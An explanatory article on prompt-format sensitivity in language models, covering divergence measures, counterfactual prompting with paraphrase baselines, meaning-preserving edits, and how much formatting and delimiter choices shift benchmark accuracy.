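# Prompt-format sensitivity as a null baseline for divergence in language model outputs

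## Output distributions, divergence and why a baseline is needed

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. Prompt-format sensitivity is the tendency of the model's output to change when the prompt's layout or wording changes but its meaning doesn't, for instance when "Answer -" replaces "Answer:". This matters because a good deal of research on language models relies on comparing outputs. A researcher changes one thing in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and takes the change in the output as a sign that the model is sensitive to gender. If a rewording that preserves the meaning changes the output just as much, the comparison is much weaker evidence than it seems. A null baseline measures how much such rewordings change the output, so that the researcher can compare the effect of changing the gender with it.

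### From a prompt to a set of probabilities

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and spaces from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies are large. Those in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares a model's output for prompts with and without cues to a user's identity, run from about 33,000 tokens to 152,000. From the sequence of tokens the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

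$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is an output distribution, the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next tokens given a prompt. The same term also covers probabilities over answer options or whole responses. To produce longer text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls this choice, and any temperature above zero means random drawing (*LLMbench*, 2026).

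The model receives the prompt only as this sequence of tokens. A colon, a blank line and the word "patient" all enter the calculation in the same way, and a change to any of them can change the logits. Prompts contain a lot of formatting and other supporting text. Few-shot examples are solved examples that the researcher places before the question. A delimiter is a character or string that separates parts of a prompt. A chat template is the fixed markup that wraps each message before the model receives it, with special tokens that mark the boundaries between messages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists system, user and assistant as the three traditional roles for those messages.

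Researchers often read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question from its first-token probabilities, counting whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" is most probable as the model's choice. This works because a letter is usually a single token, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) confirmed for A to J in each of its main tokenizers. The four probabilities rarely add up to one, so many researchers rescale them. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "A", 0.10 to "B" and the remaining 0.50 to line breaks and the openings of sentences. Dividing by the options' total of 0.50 gives 0.80 for "A" and 0.20 for "B". The rescaled figures show the balance between the options but not that half of the probability lay elsewhere.

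That missing half can matter a great deal. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the first token misleads. The response may open with "I believe", which names no option, or with the letter "A" in a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C". The paper's remedy is to write the first few words of the response for the model, so that an option letter is the natural next token. With Gemma-2-9B, an open model from 2024, this raised measured accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, from 33.9% to 72.1% without changing the model's parameters.

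Providers also limit which probabilities researchers can see. Some return log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) keeps the valid option letters among those 20, gives any missing option a provisional share of the leftover probability, and then rescales. When options are longer than one token, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and corrects for length, but it had to use the generated text for closed models because their probabilities were unavailable. In such cases, a researcher can still estimate the output distribution by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

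### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

A divergence is a number saying how far apart two output distributions are. Let $P$ be the distribution before an edit to the prompt, $Q$ the distribution after it, and $k$ an index over the answer options. The simplest measure is total variation:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn $P$ into $Q$. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no option has nonzero probability under both.

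KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) is the average log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first:

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. It is asymmetric, so exchanging $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value. It also has no upper limit, because if an option has substantial probability under $P$, its log ratio grows without bound as its probability under $Q$ approaches zero.

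Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$JSD(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \frac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1 in bits, or between 0 and about 0.693 in nats. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* prefers it to KL because a handful of tokens with very different probabilities under the two prompts would dominate a KL average. For example, the first token of a culturally specific film title may be quite likely after a prompt that hints at the user's identity and nearly impossible after a neutral one.

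The flip rate ignores probabilities and looks only at the chosen answers. Over $N$ items it is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}_i'\right]$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i'$ are the model's answers to item $i$ before and after the edit, and the bracket counts 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. With more than two versions of a prompt, one can average over all pairs, as *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) does with four renderings of each question and hence six pairs. The same work treats the flip rate as a secondary measure, partly because it depends on the software that extracts an answer from the text.

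If an edit changes the probabilities on a yes/no question from 0.80/0.20 to 0.70/0.30, total variation is half of (0.10 + 0.10), or 0.10. KL is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.70) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.30), or about 0.026 nats; in the other direction it is about 0.028. JSD compares each distribution with their average, 0.75/0.25, and is about 0.010 bits. "Yes" is still the more likely answer, so the edit does not count as a flip.

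| Probability of "yes" | Total variation | KL (nats) | JSD (bits) | Answer flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.010 | No |
| 0.95 to 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.021 | No |
| 0.52 to 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | Yes |

KL and JSD both roughly double when the same shift of 0.10 happens near certainty, because there the less likely answer triples in probability. The only case in which the answer flips has by far the smallest divergence. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they all report JSD or all report its square root, which *AdaSD* (2025) calls the Jensen-Shannon distance. In the first row, the distance is 0.098, ten times the divergence.

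### Why zero is the wrong comparison

In counterfactual prompting, a researcher edits one concept in a prompt, holds the rest constant and measures the change in the output. If the output changes, the researcher concludes that the model must be sensitive to the concept, since nothing else in the prompt changed.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, put this inference to a simple test. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical question-answering benchmark, having removed the questions in which gender was clinically relevant. They then swapped the gendered words in each. A model with 8 billion parameters from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. On its own the figure looks like evidence of gender bias in diagnosis. But when they left gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each question, changing a similar share of the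 tokens, the same model changed its answer on 14.1%. (A larger model in the same experiment did react somewhat more to the gender swap than to the paraphrase.)

Changing a concept in a prompt requires changing its words. One of the patient descriptions that Yang and colleagues used is 58 tokens long and concerns a 28-year-old woman whose arms ache when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, as does replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache". Both edits can change the logits, but only the gender swap changes a fact about the patient. Yang and colleagues borrow a term from causal inference and call any edit to a concept a compound treatment, because it changes the concept and the wording together. A divergence above zero therefore shows only that the output depends on the prompt's tokens.

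What the researcher needs in place of zero is the divergence that a change of wording would produce anyway. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, write down the average of this quantity for a prompt $x$:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Pi(x)}\left[D\big(P(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)\right]$$

$\Pi(x)$ is a distribution over slightly altered versions of $x$. When every version keeps the meaning, $S(x)$ is the average divergence due to wording. $D$ can be any of the divergences above. The null baseline is the whole distribution of divergences across these versions, and $S(x)$ is its mean. The spread matters too, because a targeted edit whose divergence is slightly above the mean may still be well within the range that rewording produces.

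A baseline is also useful outside prompt editing. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation of 0.49 between labels from a group of models and human labels, only slightly more than the 0.45 between different human annotators.

Patients who take any pill at all often report feeling better, so a drug trial gives some of them a placebo and tests whether the drug does more. Yang and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase can play much the same role for prompts. The null hypothesis is then that the targeted edit moves the output no further, on average, than a meaning-preserving change does. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For the flip rates of 14.9% and 14.1%, it was 0.272, so a gap at least that large would appear in roughly a quarter of such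 experiments even if gender had no effect beyond that of rewording.

Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, most often 0.05. A type I error, or false alarm, is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. With a threshold of 0.05, false alarms are expected in one out of twenty tests of a true null. When Yang and colleagues simulated data in which the targeted edit had no effect of its own, their tests produced false alarms 4.3% of the time on average, close to the expected 5%. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. It rises with the number of prompts and falls as the baseline becomes noisier. A test with little power will often return a high p-value even when the model does respond to the concept.

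The conclusion depends on the choice of null hypothesis. If a researcher tests only whether the edit changes the output at all, the test will reject nearly every time given enough prompts, because almost any edit changes the output probabilities, if only in the third decimal place. The rejection correctly indicates that changing the tokens affected the output, but it may be a false alarm about gender, and a larger dataset makes such a false alarm more likely.

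### Sampling, surface form and the concept itself

A difference between two responses can come from sampling noise, which is the variation between responses to one unchanged prompt, from surface form, which is the prompt's particular words, order and layout, or from the concept itself. Only the difference that remains after accounting for the first two can count as the effect of the concept. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) make a similar division in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* for studies that put questions from international values surveys to language models. They argue that earlier work treated the variation in the answers as cultural signal without ruling out the other two sources.

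They measured each part for twelve models and ten survey questions. They estimated sampling noise from ten runs of one fixed prompt and the effect of wording from thirty versions of the instructions, then divided the sum of the two by the spread between the models' average answers. The combined noise exceeded that spread in 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question they could score (42%). This result calls for some caution because the thirty versions included a friendly and a combative tone, which some readers would regard as more than a change of surface form. The signal is also a difference between models, whereas a test of a targeted edit measures a difference within one model.

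Sampling noise can be large enough to be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses to each. Repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas per response, and the choice of prompt for only 4.2%. For the originality of the ideas, repeated runs accounted for 10.6% and the choice of prompt for 36.4%. Only four of the ten prompts were minor variations on the basic one, so the share due to prompts does not measure the effect of surface form alone. A researcher who collects one response per prompt cannot separate these sources, and will tend to credit the prompt with differences that another run of the same prompt would also have produced.

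Reading next-token probabilities removes the random draw, since a single pass through the model yields the whole distribution. Setting the temperature to zero nearly does the same for generated text, although Haase and colleagues note that parallel processing and request batching still cause some variation between runs. Neither step removes the effect of the prompt's surface form. A model that always gives the same answer to one wording may consistently give a different answer to another.

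*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides uncertainty differently, into ambiguity in the input, gaps in the model's knowledge and randomness in decoding, to explain why an answer is unreliable. It treats disagreement between answers to paraphrases as a sign that the question may be underspecified. When a targeted edit is being judged, the same disagreement is the background that the edit's effect has to exceed. Estimating that background requires a set of edits that change only the wording.

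## Which changes to a prompt leave its meaning intact

A rewording belongs in the null baseline if a competent reader would say that it leaves the request and its correct answer unchanged. That standard works well enough for one pair of prompts, but a baseline may need hundreds of rewordings, and the researcher has to decide beforehand which ones qualify. If some of them alter the meaning, the baseline is too high and can hide a real effect. If they are all as slight as an extra space, a targeted edit may produce more divergence than the baseline merely because it changes more text.

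### Equivalence by grammar

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives the strictest definition of a meaning-preserving change. Its tool, FormatSpread, measures how much a model's accuracy varies between equivalent layouts of a task. The tool keeps the text of each question and uses a small grammar to vary only the headings, punctuation and spacing around it.

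The basic unit of the grammar is a field. It consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text of the item. A casing function puts the descriptor in capitals, lower case or title case, or leaves it as it is:

$$B_1(d,s,f) = f(d)\;s\;\{\text{text}\}$$

Here $d$ is the descriptor, $s$ the separator and $f$ the casing function. Another rule joins several fields with a string $c$, which may be a line break, a comma or a pair of vertical bars:

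$$B_2(X_1,\dots,X_n,c) = X_1\,c\,X_2\,c\,\dots\,c\,X_n$$

Two formats are equivalent if the same rules produce them and their descriptors match. For single fields this means

$$B_1(d_1,s_1,f_1) \sim B_1(d_2,s_2,f_2) \iff d_1 = d_2$$

and for joined fields, each field must be equivalent to the one in the same position in the other format. The separator, the casing and the joining string don't appear in the condition, so they can vary within lists of permitted values. One of the formats that Sclar and colleagues use as an illustration can change like this:

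```
Original              Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}

New casing            PASSAGE: {text} || ANSWER: {text}

New separator         PASSAGE - {text} || ANSWER - {text}

New joining string    PASSAGE - {text}
                      ANSWER - {text}
```

All four versions are equivalent. The dash has to replace both colons because separators that match in the original must change together. Replacing "Passage" with "Extract" would break the equivalence, and so would putting the answer field first. If the listed options change from A and B to I and II, FormatSpread also changes "(A or B)" to "(I or II)" in the instruction so that the prompt still makes sense.

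Sclar and colleagues judged which formats are equivalent when they wrote the grammar by hand and filled its lists with values common in human-written prompts. They checked that it could generate the formats of more than 100 existing tasks. A program can then use the grammar to decide whether any two formats are equivalent. The definition isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on any model's output, but it assumes without testing that equivalent formats share a meaning. The assumption is safe for swapping a colon for a dash, largely because the class of equivalent formats is so narrow. Sclar and colleagues left out even synonyms for the descriptors, though they note that a user could add them. A baseline built this way measures sensitivity to layout and may understate sensitivity to wording.

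### Equivalence by the user's list

A simpler approach, used in *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025), is to let the user decide. The user supplies a base query and variants that differ from it only in ways the user considers irrelevant, such as the full stops in "R.A. Fisher". The null hypothesis is composite because it includes any of the output distributions that these variants produce. Without the variants, a test with enough samples would flag even a difference in punctuation that the user doesn't care about.

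The list can include changes that a layout grammar can't, such as synonyms, reordered examples or a completely rewritten paragraph. Other researchers can also read it and object to particular entries. But two sensible people may draw up different lists and reach different conclusions about the same targeted edit. The list becomes circular only if the user revises it after seeing the model's outputs. The user could then lower the baseline by dropping a variant because the model reacted strongly to it, or raise the baseline by adding variants until an unwelcome effect disappears.

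### Equivalence by interpretation

Hiremath and Hiremath, who average a model's divergence over altered versions of a prompt, also state when those versions count as keeping the meaning. Let $z$ be a possible interpretation of a prompt $x$, and $p(z\,|\,x)$ the probability that this interpretation is the intended one. A set of changes preserves meaning if, for every altered version $x'$ in it,

$$TV\big(p(z\,|\,x),\;p(z\,|\,x')\big) \approx 0$$

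Suppose 70% of readers take the instruction "List the patients with asthma and diabetes" to mean patients with both conditions, and 30% take it to mean patients with either. Swapping the two diseases leaves those shares unchanged, so the total variation is 0. "List the patients with asthma and those with diabetes" adds only two words but might change the shares to 5% and 95%, a total variation of 0.65. An ambiguous prompt can therefore have meaning-preserving variants, as long as they are ambiguous in the same way.

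The definition refers to interpretations of the text, not the model's behaviour, so in principle it avoids circularity. But nobody can observe $p(z\,|\,x)$, as Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge, and they set no threshold for "approximately zero". In practice, they generate paraphrases with another model and check that the correct label hasn't changed. They treat small changes to punctuation and casing as safe without checking them.

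An edit can change a prompt's meaning without changing its correct label. One of their examples asks whether "The committee may recommend approval" implies "The proposal will be approved". Changing "may" to "will probably" makes a stronger claim about the committee, but it still doesn't establish whether the proposal will be approved, so the label stays the same and the label check would accept the edit.

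Substitutes for $p(z\,|\,x)$ can also reintroduce circularity. Hiremath and Hiremath estimate a prompt's ambiguity from how much the model's own answers vary, in some cases across paraphrases. A researcher who used the same estimate to decide which paraphrases keep the meaning would exclude exactly those that changed the model's answers, so the baseline would be close to zero by construction.

### Hard cases

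Replacing a colon with a dash preserves a prompt's meaning under all three definitions, provided the user has listed it. Most other edits fall outside FormatSpread's grammar, so someone has to judge whether they preserve the meaning.

Reordering few-shot examples leaves a prompt's meaning intact for a reader who treats them as separate illustrations of the task. This is less certain if the examples run from easy to hard, or if the last four all have the answer "A", because the order then suggests a pattern. Sclar and colleagues kept the choice and order of examples fixed to study layout alone. Changes to a chat template are also doubtful, since a change that means nothing to a human reader may remove markup on which the developer trained the model. Whether a synonym preserves meaning depends on the word and the setting. For example, "discomfort" can replace "pain" more safely in a restaurant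 review than in a medical history.

Yang and colleagues began prompts with a sentence that was meant to be irrelevant. For medical notes they used "A family member came with me to the appointment." This has nothing to do with most diagnoses, but one of their questions was whether the patient could manage the condition at home, and a clinician might reasonably see a family member as someone who could help. "This profile has been viewed", which they placed before professional biographies, seems a safer choice.

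Raising a patient's age from 28 to 29 changes a fact, and therefore the prompt's meaning, but it has no bearing on the question "Is this patient male?" Yang and colleagues used this edit with that question as a negative control, an edit that should have no effect. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, the age edit and a paraphrase of similar size did not differ significantly on four of their five measures. The difference on the fifth, KL divergence, was barely significant (p = 0.046). Raising a patient's age from 49 to 50 would be a poor control if the question were about a screening programme that starts at 50.

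Rewording a clinical note can leave every fact intact, but Yang and colleagues warn that even small changes can shift its emphasis, how reliable the patient seems or which diagnoses look plausible. They conclude that no rewording is guaranteed to keep the note's meaning. Their own baseline consists of rewordings like these, so some of the divergence in it may be a response to changed meaning. This makes their test conservative, because a targeted edit has to cause more divergence to exceed the baseline. If the edit fails to exceed it, that is weaker evidence that the model ignores the targeted concept.

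### Whether layout is itself information

A more basic objection to treating format as neutral is that layout is evidence of where a text comes from. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and this evidence helps with prediction. A numbered question followed by four lettered options probably comes from an exam, while the same question in lower case without punctuation more likely comes from a forum. Exam papers and forum posts continue differently, so a good predictor should give different probabilities after the two layouts. The divergence would then reflect a correct inference about the source.

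Sclar and colleagues found that a model's internal state at least contains the information needed for such an inference. They took the internal state of LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, just before it produced its first token, and trained a separate classifier to tell from it which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks, even after they compressed the 4,096 numbers in each state to 100. However, the classifier may have picked up only traces of the punctuation, so its success doesn't show that the model associates a format with exams or forums.

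If layout carries information about the source, it should push the answers in a direction that one can predict. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, measure this kind of push for instructions. They kept pairs of sentences fixed and varied whether the instruction emphasised support, contradiction or missing information. For a label $c$ and a prompt $p_c$ that emphasises it, they calculate

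$$\text{BiasShift}_c = P(\hat{y} = c\,|\,p_c) - P(\hat{y} = c\,|\,p_{\text{neutral}})$$

which is the increase in the share of answers that are $c$. Across this and two other experiments, with three models of up to 7 billion parameters, they report that prompts differed in the direction of their effects as well as in the size. Their instructions openly stress different things, so the result supports the objection for wording but says little about dashes and line breaks. For layout, the available evidence points more towards idiosyncrasy. When one format scored below another with LLaMA-2-7B, Sclar and colleagues found the same ranking with LLaMA-2-13B in only 57% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Two closely related models would probably agree more often if the formats told them something useful about the task.

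Even if the objection is right, a null baseline is still possible. A control for gender only has to be free of information about gender. A layout that suggests an exam can be used as a control, so long as it gives no hint of whether the patient is a man or a woman. Under the interpretation-based definition, the distribution over readings may change, but the gender a reader would infer must stay the same.

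An edit that is irrelevant to the concept being tested isn't necessarily benign. Moving a patient's pain from the arms to the chest gives no information about gender, but it should change the diagnosis, so a baseline made of such edits would hide almost any gender effect. Yang and colleagues therefore define a benign change as one that they wouldn't expect to affect the output. They compare choosing such a change to choosing a control condition, which depends on the purpose of the experiment. The expectation has to come from the task, because basing it on the model's observed behaviour would make the definition circular.

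The same edit can be a control in one study and the target in another. Yang and colleagues test the effect of adding words such as "maybe" and "I think" to a patient's account, a change another researcher might treat as purely stylistic. Similarly, if a researcher is testing whether a model distinguishes exams from ordinary requests, switching to exam formatting is the targeted edit, and the researcher needs a different baseline.

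### How people respond to the same rewordings

All of these definitions rely on someone's opinion of what a competent reader would notice. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested reworded instructions on people. They sorted the rewordings in advance into a neutral group, which they expected to have little effect on people's answers, and a sensitive group, which they expected to affect them. The neutral group included synonyms, typos, and changes to capitalization, punctuation and the order of the answer labels. The sensitive group included different labels, added definitions and requests for a confidence score.

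Li and colleagues recruited annotators in the United States to rate the offensiveness of texts and to classify emotions. Each task had an original instruction and nine altered ones. The study collected answers from ten people for each combination of instruction and item, and no one saw more than one version of a task's instruction. Five open models from 2023 and 2024 also answered each item 100 times under each instruction. The divergences below are JSDs from the original instruction in the offensiveness task. The first four changes belong to the neutral group.

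| Change to the instruction | Five models, lowest to highest | People | Significant change in people's answers (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label order reversed | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Conjunction changed | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.31 | No |
| Typing error in a label | 0.09 to 0.51 | 0.29 | No |
| Labels in capitals | 0.11 to 0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| Labels of different intensity | 0.19 to 0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
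| Labels of different granularity | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Definitions added | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Confidence score requested | 0.19 to 0.43 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Request to be careful | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.30 | No |

Across both tasks, the average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The gap most likely comes from sample size, as Li and colleagues suspect, rather than from greater sensitivity in people. Two sets of ten answers drawn from the same distribution over five equally common labels have an expected JSD of roughly 0.15 bits. With 100 answers in each set, the expected JSD is about a tenth of that.

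The variation between instructions is more informative. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the choice of rewording affected the models' answers much more. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, however. Li and colleagues chose six of the nine altered instructions because they had changed the models' answers the most, the least or by a moderate amount, which guaranteed a wide range for the models.

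The significance tests compare people's answers under each altered instruction with their answers under the original, so they don't depend on how models compare with people. Across the two tasks, people's answers changed significantly for two of the eight neutral rewordings and six of the ten sensitive ones. With eighteen tests at a threshold of 0.05, about one false positive is expected even if no rewording has an effect. The division into neutral and sensitive changes is therefore roughly right for people, with exceptions. Reversing the labels affected offensiveness ratings, and a typing error in the labels affected emotion classification.

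A shift in people's answers doesn't prove that the meaning changed, because someone can understand a question and still favour the option that comes first. A non-significant result from ten people per item doesn't prove that a rewording is neutral either. But the comparison helps with choosing a baseline. Putting the labels in capitals had no detectable effect on people in either task, yet it produced a JSD of 0.45 in Falcon3-7B's offensiveness ratings. An edit like that is a good candidate for the null baseline because it changes the model's output while people seem to treat the two prompts as the same.

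## How far formatting and delimiters move a model's answers

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues published the first systematic measurements of how much a model's answers change when a prompt's layout changes but its meaning doesn't. They ran FormatSpread on 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. The model answers multiple-choice questions in 19 of the tasks and sorts texts into categories in the other 34. They tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5.

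### FormatSpread's search and results

The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. For formats $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and a set of items $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\text{spread} = \max_i\, m(p_i,\mathcal{D}) - \min_i\, m(p_i,\mathcal{D})$$

where $m$ is the accuracy. Testing every format on every item is expensive. With 320 formats and 2,500 items, it would take 800,000 runs of the model. FormatSpread avoids most of them with Thompson sampling, a method for finding the best of several options when every trial has a cost. It keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy in the form of a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as results come in:

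$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + S_i,\; \beta + N_i - S_i)$$

$N_i$ is the number of items tried with format $i$, and $S_i$ is the number the model got right. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the starting estimate, which is close to the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round, the program draws one value at random from every curve, tries the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's curve. A format with few trials has a wide curve, so it sometimes produces a high draw and is tried again, while one that has clearly done badly is rarely retried. The program uses half its runs to find the best format. It uses the other half to find the worst, choosing the lowest draw instead and keeping the results from the first half. With 40,000 runs, or 5% of the full 800,000, the estimated spread was within 2 accuracy points of the true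 one.

With just ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across the models and numbers of few-shot examples. In a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points for every LLaMA-2 setting, and it reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B. The spread persisted with larger models, with instruction tuning, and with five examples instead of one.

Sclar and colleagues then searched 320 formats per task with the two models that were most expensive to run:

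| Model | Scoring | Median spread | Top quarter of tasks | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, one example | Probability ranking | 17.1 | 29.2 or more | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prefix matching | 6.4 | 14.8 or more | 56.2 |

Probability ranking picks the most probable valid option. Prefix matching checks whether the generated text begins with the correct answer, and it was used for GPT-3.5 because the model's full probabilities weren't available. In the other experiments, prefix matching usually produced larger spreads than probability ranking, so the difference in scoring probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's lower median.

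Spreads of this size can reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, switching formats put the other ahead by at least 2 points 14.1% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. The significance test accounts for the choice of items but not of format, so it can support opposite conclusions about the same two models.

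### The effect of a single change

Sclar and colleagues also changed one element of a format at a time, such as a separator or the casing of the headings, and sampled 30 of these changes for each task. Accuracy moved by at least 5 points for 24% of the changes when answers were scored by prefix matching, and for 11% when they were scored by probability ranking.

Some effects were far larger. In one task, the model must identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage concerns. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so 4.3% suggests that the model gave the same rarely correct answer to nearly every passage. In another task, changing the headings from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

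Knowing which formatting element changed helps little in predicting the effect. Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B with 500 formats for each of 31 tasks, looking for pairs of choices for the same element whose accuracy distributions barely overlapped. They found such a pair for the separator after a heading in 22% of tasks, for the numbering style in 10%, and for casing in none. Casing can still matter a great deal within one format, as the lower-case example shows, but its effect depends on the rest of the layout.

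They also took chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, close to the one-third expected if the three accuracies were in random order. The share would have been more than half if similar formats had similar accuracies. A researcher therefore can't test a few formats and assume that similar ones will give similar results. The baseline has to come from a random sample of the whole set of acceptable formats.

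### Why the spread grows with the number of formats

Trying another format can raise the spread but can't lower it. If a researcher draws formats at random and no two have the same accuracy, the eleventh has a 2 in 11 chance of being the new best or worst. Between the tenth format and the twentieth, the spread has a 76% chance of increasing. Many of these increases are slight, but Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty raises the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

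The rate of growth depends on how the accuracies vary. For LLaMA-2-7B, the standard deviation across 500 formats was about 4 points in the median task. If accuracies followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the expected spread would be:

| Number of formats | Expected spread (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 12.3 |
| 20 | 14.9 |
| 320 | about 23 |

The normal distribution is only an approximation, but it works well for small numbers of formats. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) measured spreads over ten formats per task. For the four models whose spread and standard deviation it reports side by side, the spread was 3.0 to 3.3 times the standard deviation, compared with the 3.1 that the normal distribution predicts.

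This makes the spread a poor threshold for judging a targeted edit. Suppose a researcher says that swapping a patient's gender has an effect only if it changes accuracy by more than the formatting spread. In the example above, the threshold for the same model would be about 12 points with ten formats and 23 with 320. A researcher who wanted to dismiss an effect could do so by trying more formats.

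The comparison is also unequal, because the gender swap gives a single difference, while the spread is the largest of many. The appropriate comparison is with the difference between two randomly chosen formats, which in this example averages 4.5 points and has a 95th percentile of about 11. Testing more formats makes the estimate of that percentile more precise without pushing it upwards.

When the threshold is the largest of several control divergences, the false-alarm rate depends on the number of controls. If the targeted edit has no effect of its own, its divergence is as likely as any control's to be the largest, so the false-alarm rate is 1 in 11 with ten controls and 1 in 321 with 320. A researcher who reports a maximum therefore needs to report how many control formats it was taken from.

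### Changing only the delimiter

FormatSpread varies several parts of a layout at once. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varies only the character between few-shot examples. It tests 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, on four open instruction-tuned models from 2024. The models answer questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

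The table gives the spread across the 30 characters, in accuracy points. A figure after an arrow is the spread when the researchers added a sentence naming the delimiter to the prompt. They didn't run this variant with Gemma, which has no system prompt.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 → 17.5 | 5.8 → 6.4 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 → 15.7 | 1.8 → 6.2 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
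| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 → 16.5 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 40.0 → 17.9 |

On MMLU, the three smaller models have spreads of 18.3 to 29.4 points, which Su and colleagues equate with about three years of progress on the benchmark. They also report that the choice of delimiter can put any model at the top of the MMLU ranking, but their full results show that this requires giving different models different delimiters. When the three smaller models all use the same character, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five, so Llama-3.1-8B never leads.

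The evidence is mixed on whether increasing Llama from 8 to 70 billion parameters makes it more robust, though they conclude that it doesn't. The spread rose on CommonsenseQA but fell on ARC-Challenge and slightly on MMLU. The standard deviation across delimiters on MMLU rose from 3.7 to 4.1 points. The improvement isn't consistent, but with two models and three benchmarks, no clear trend emerges either.

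GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, had the largest MMLU spread, scoring 78.59% with "@" as the delimiter and 32.97% with "?". Su and colleagues couldn't get the necessary probabilities, so they extracted its answers from generated text, using a rule they rewrote after the original one failed. Some of the 45.6-point gap may therefore come from answers that the rule misread. The colon gave 48.89%, and the other 28 delimiters gave between 61.00% and 78.59%, so leaving out the question mark and the colon would reduce the spread to 17.6 points.

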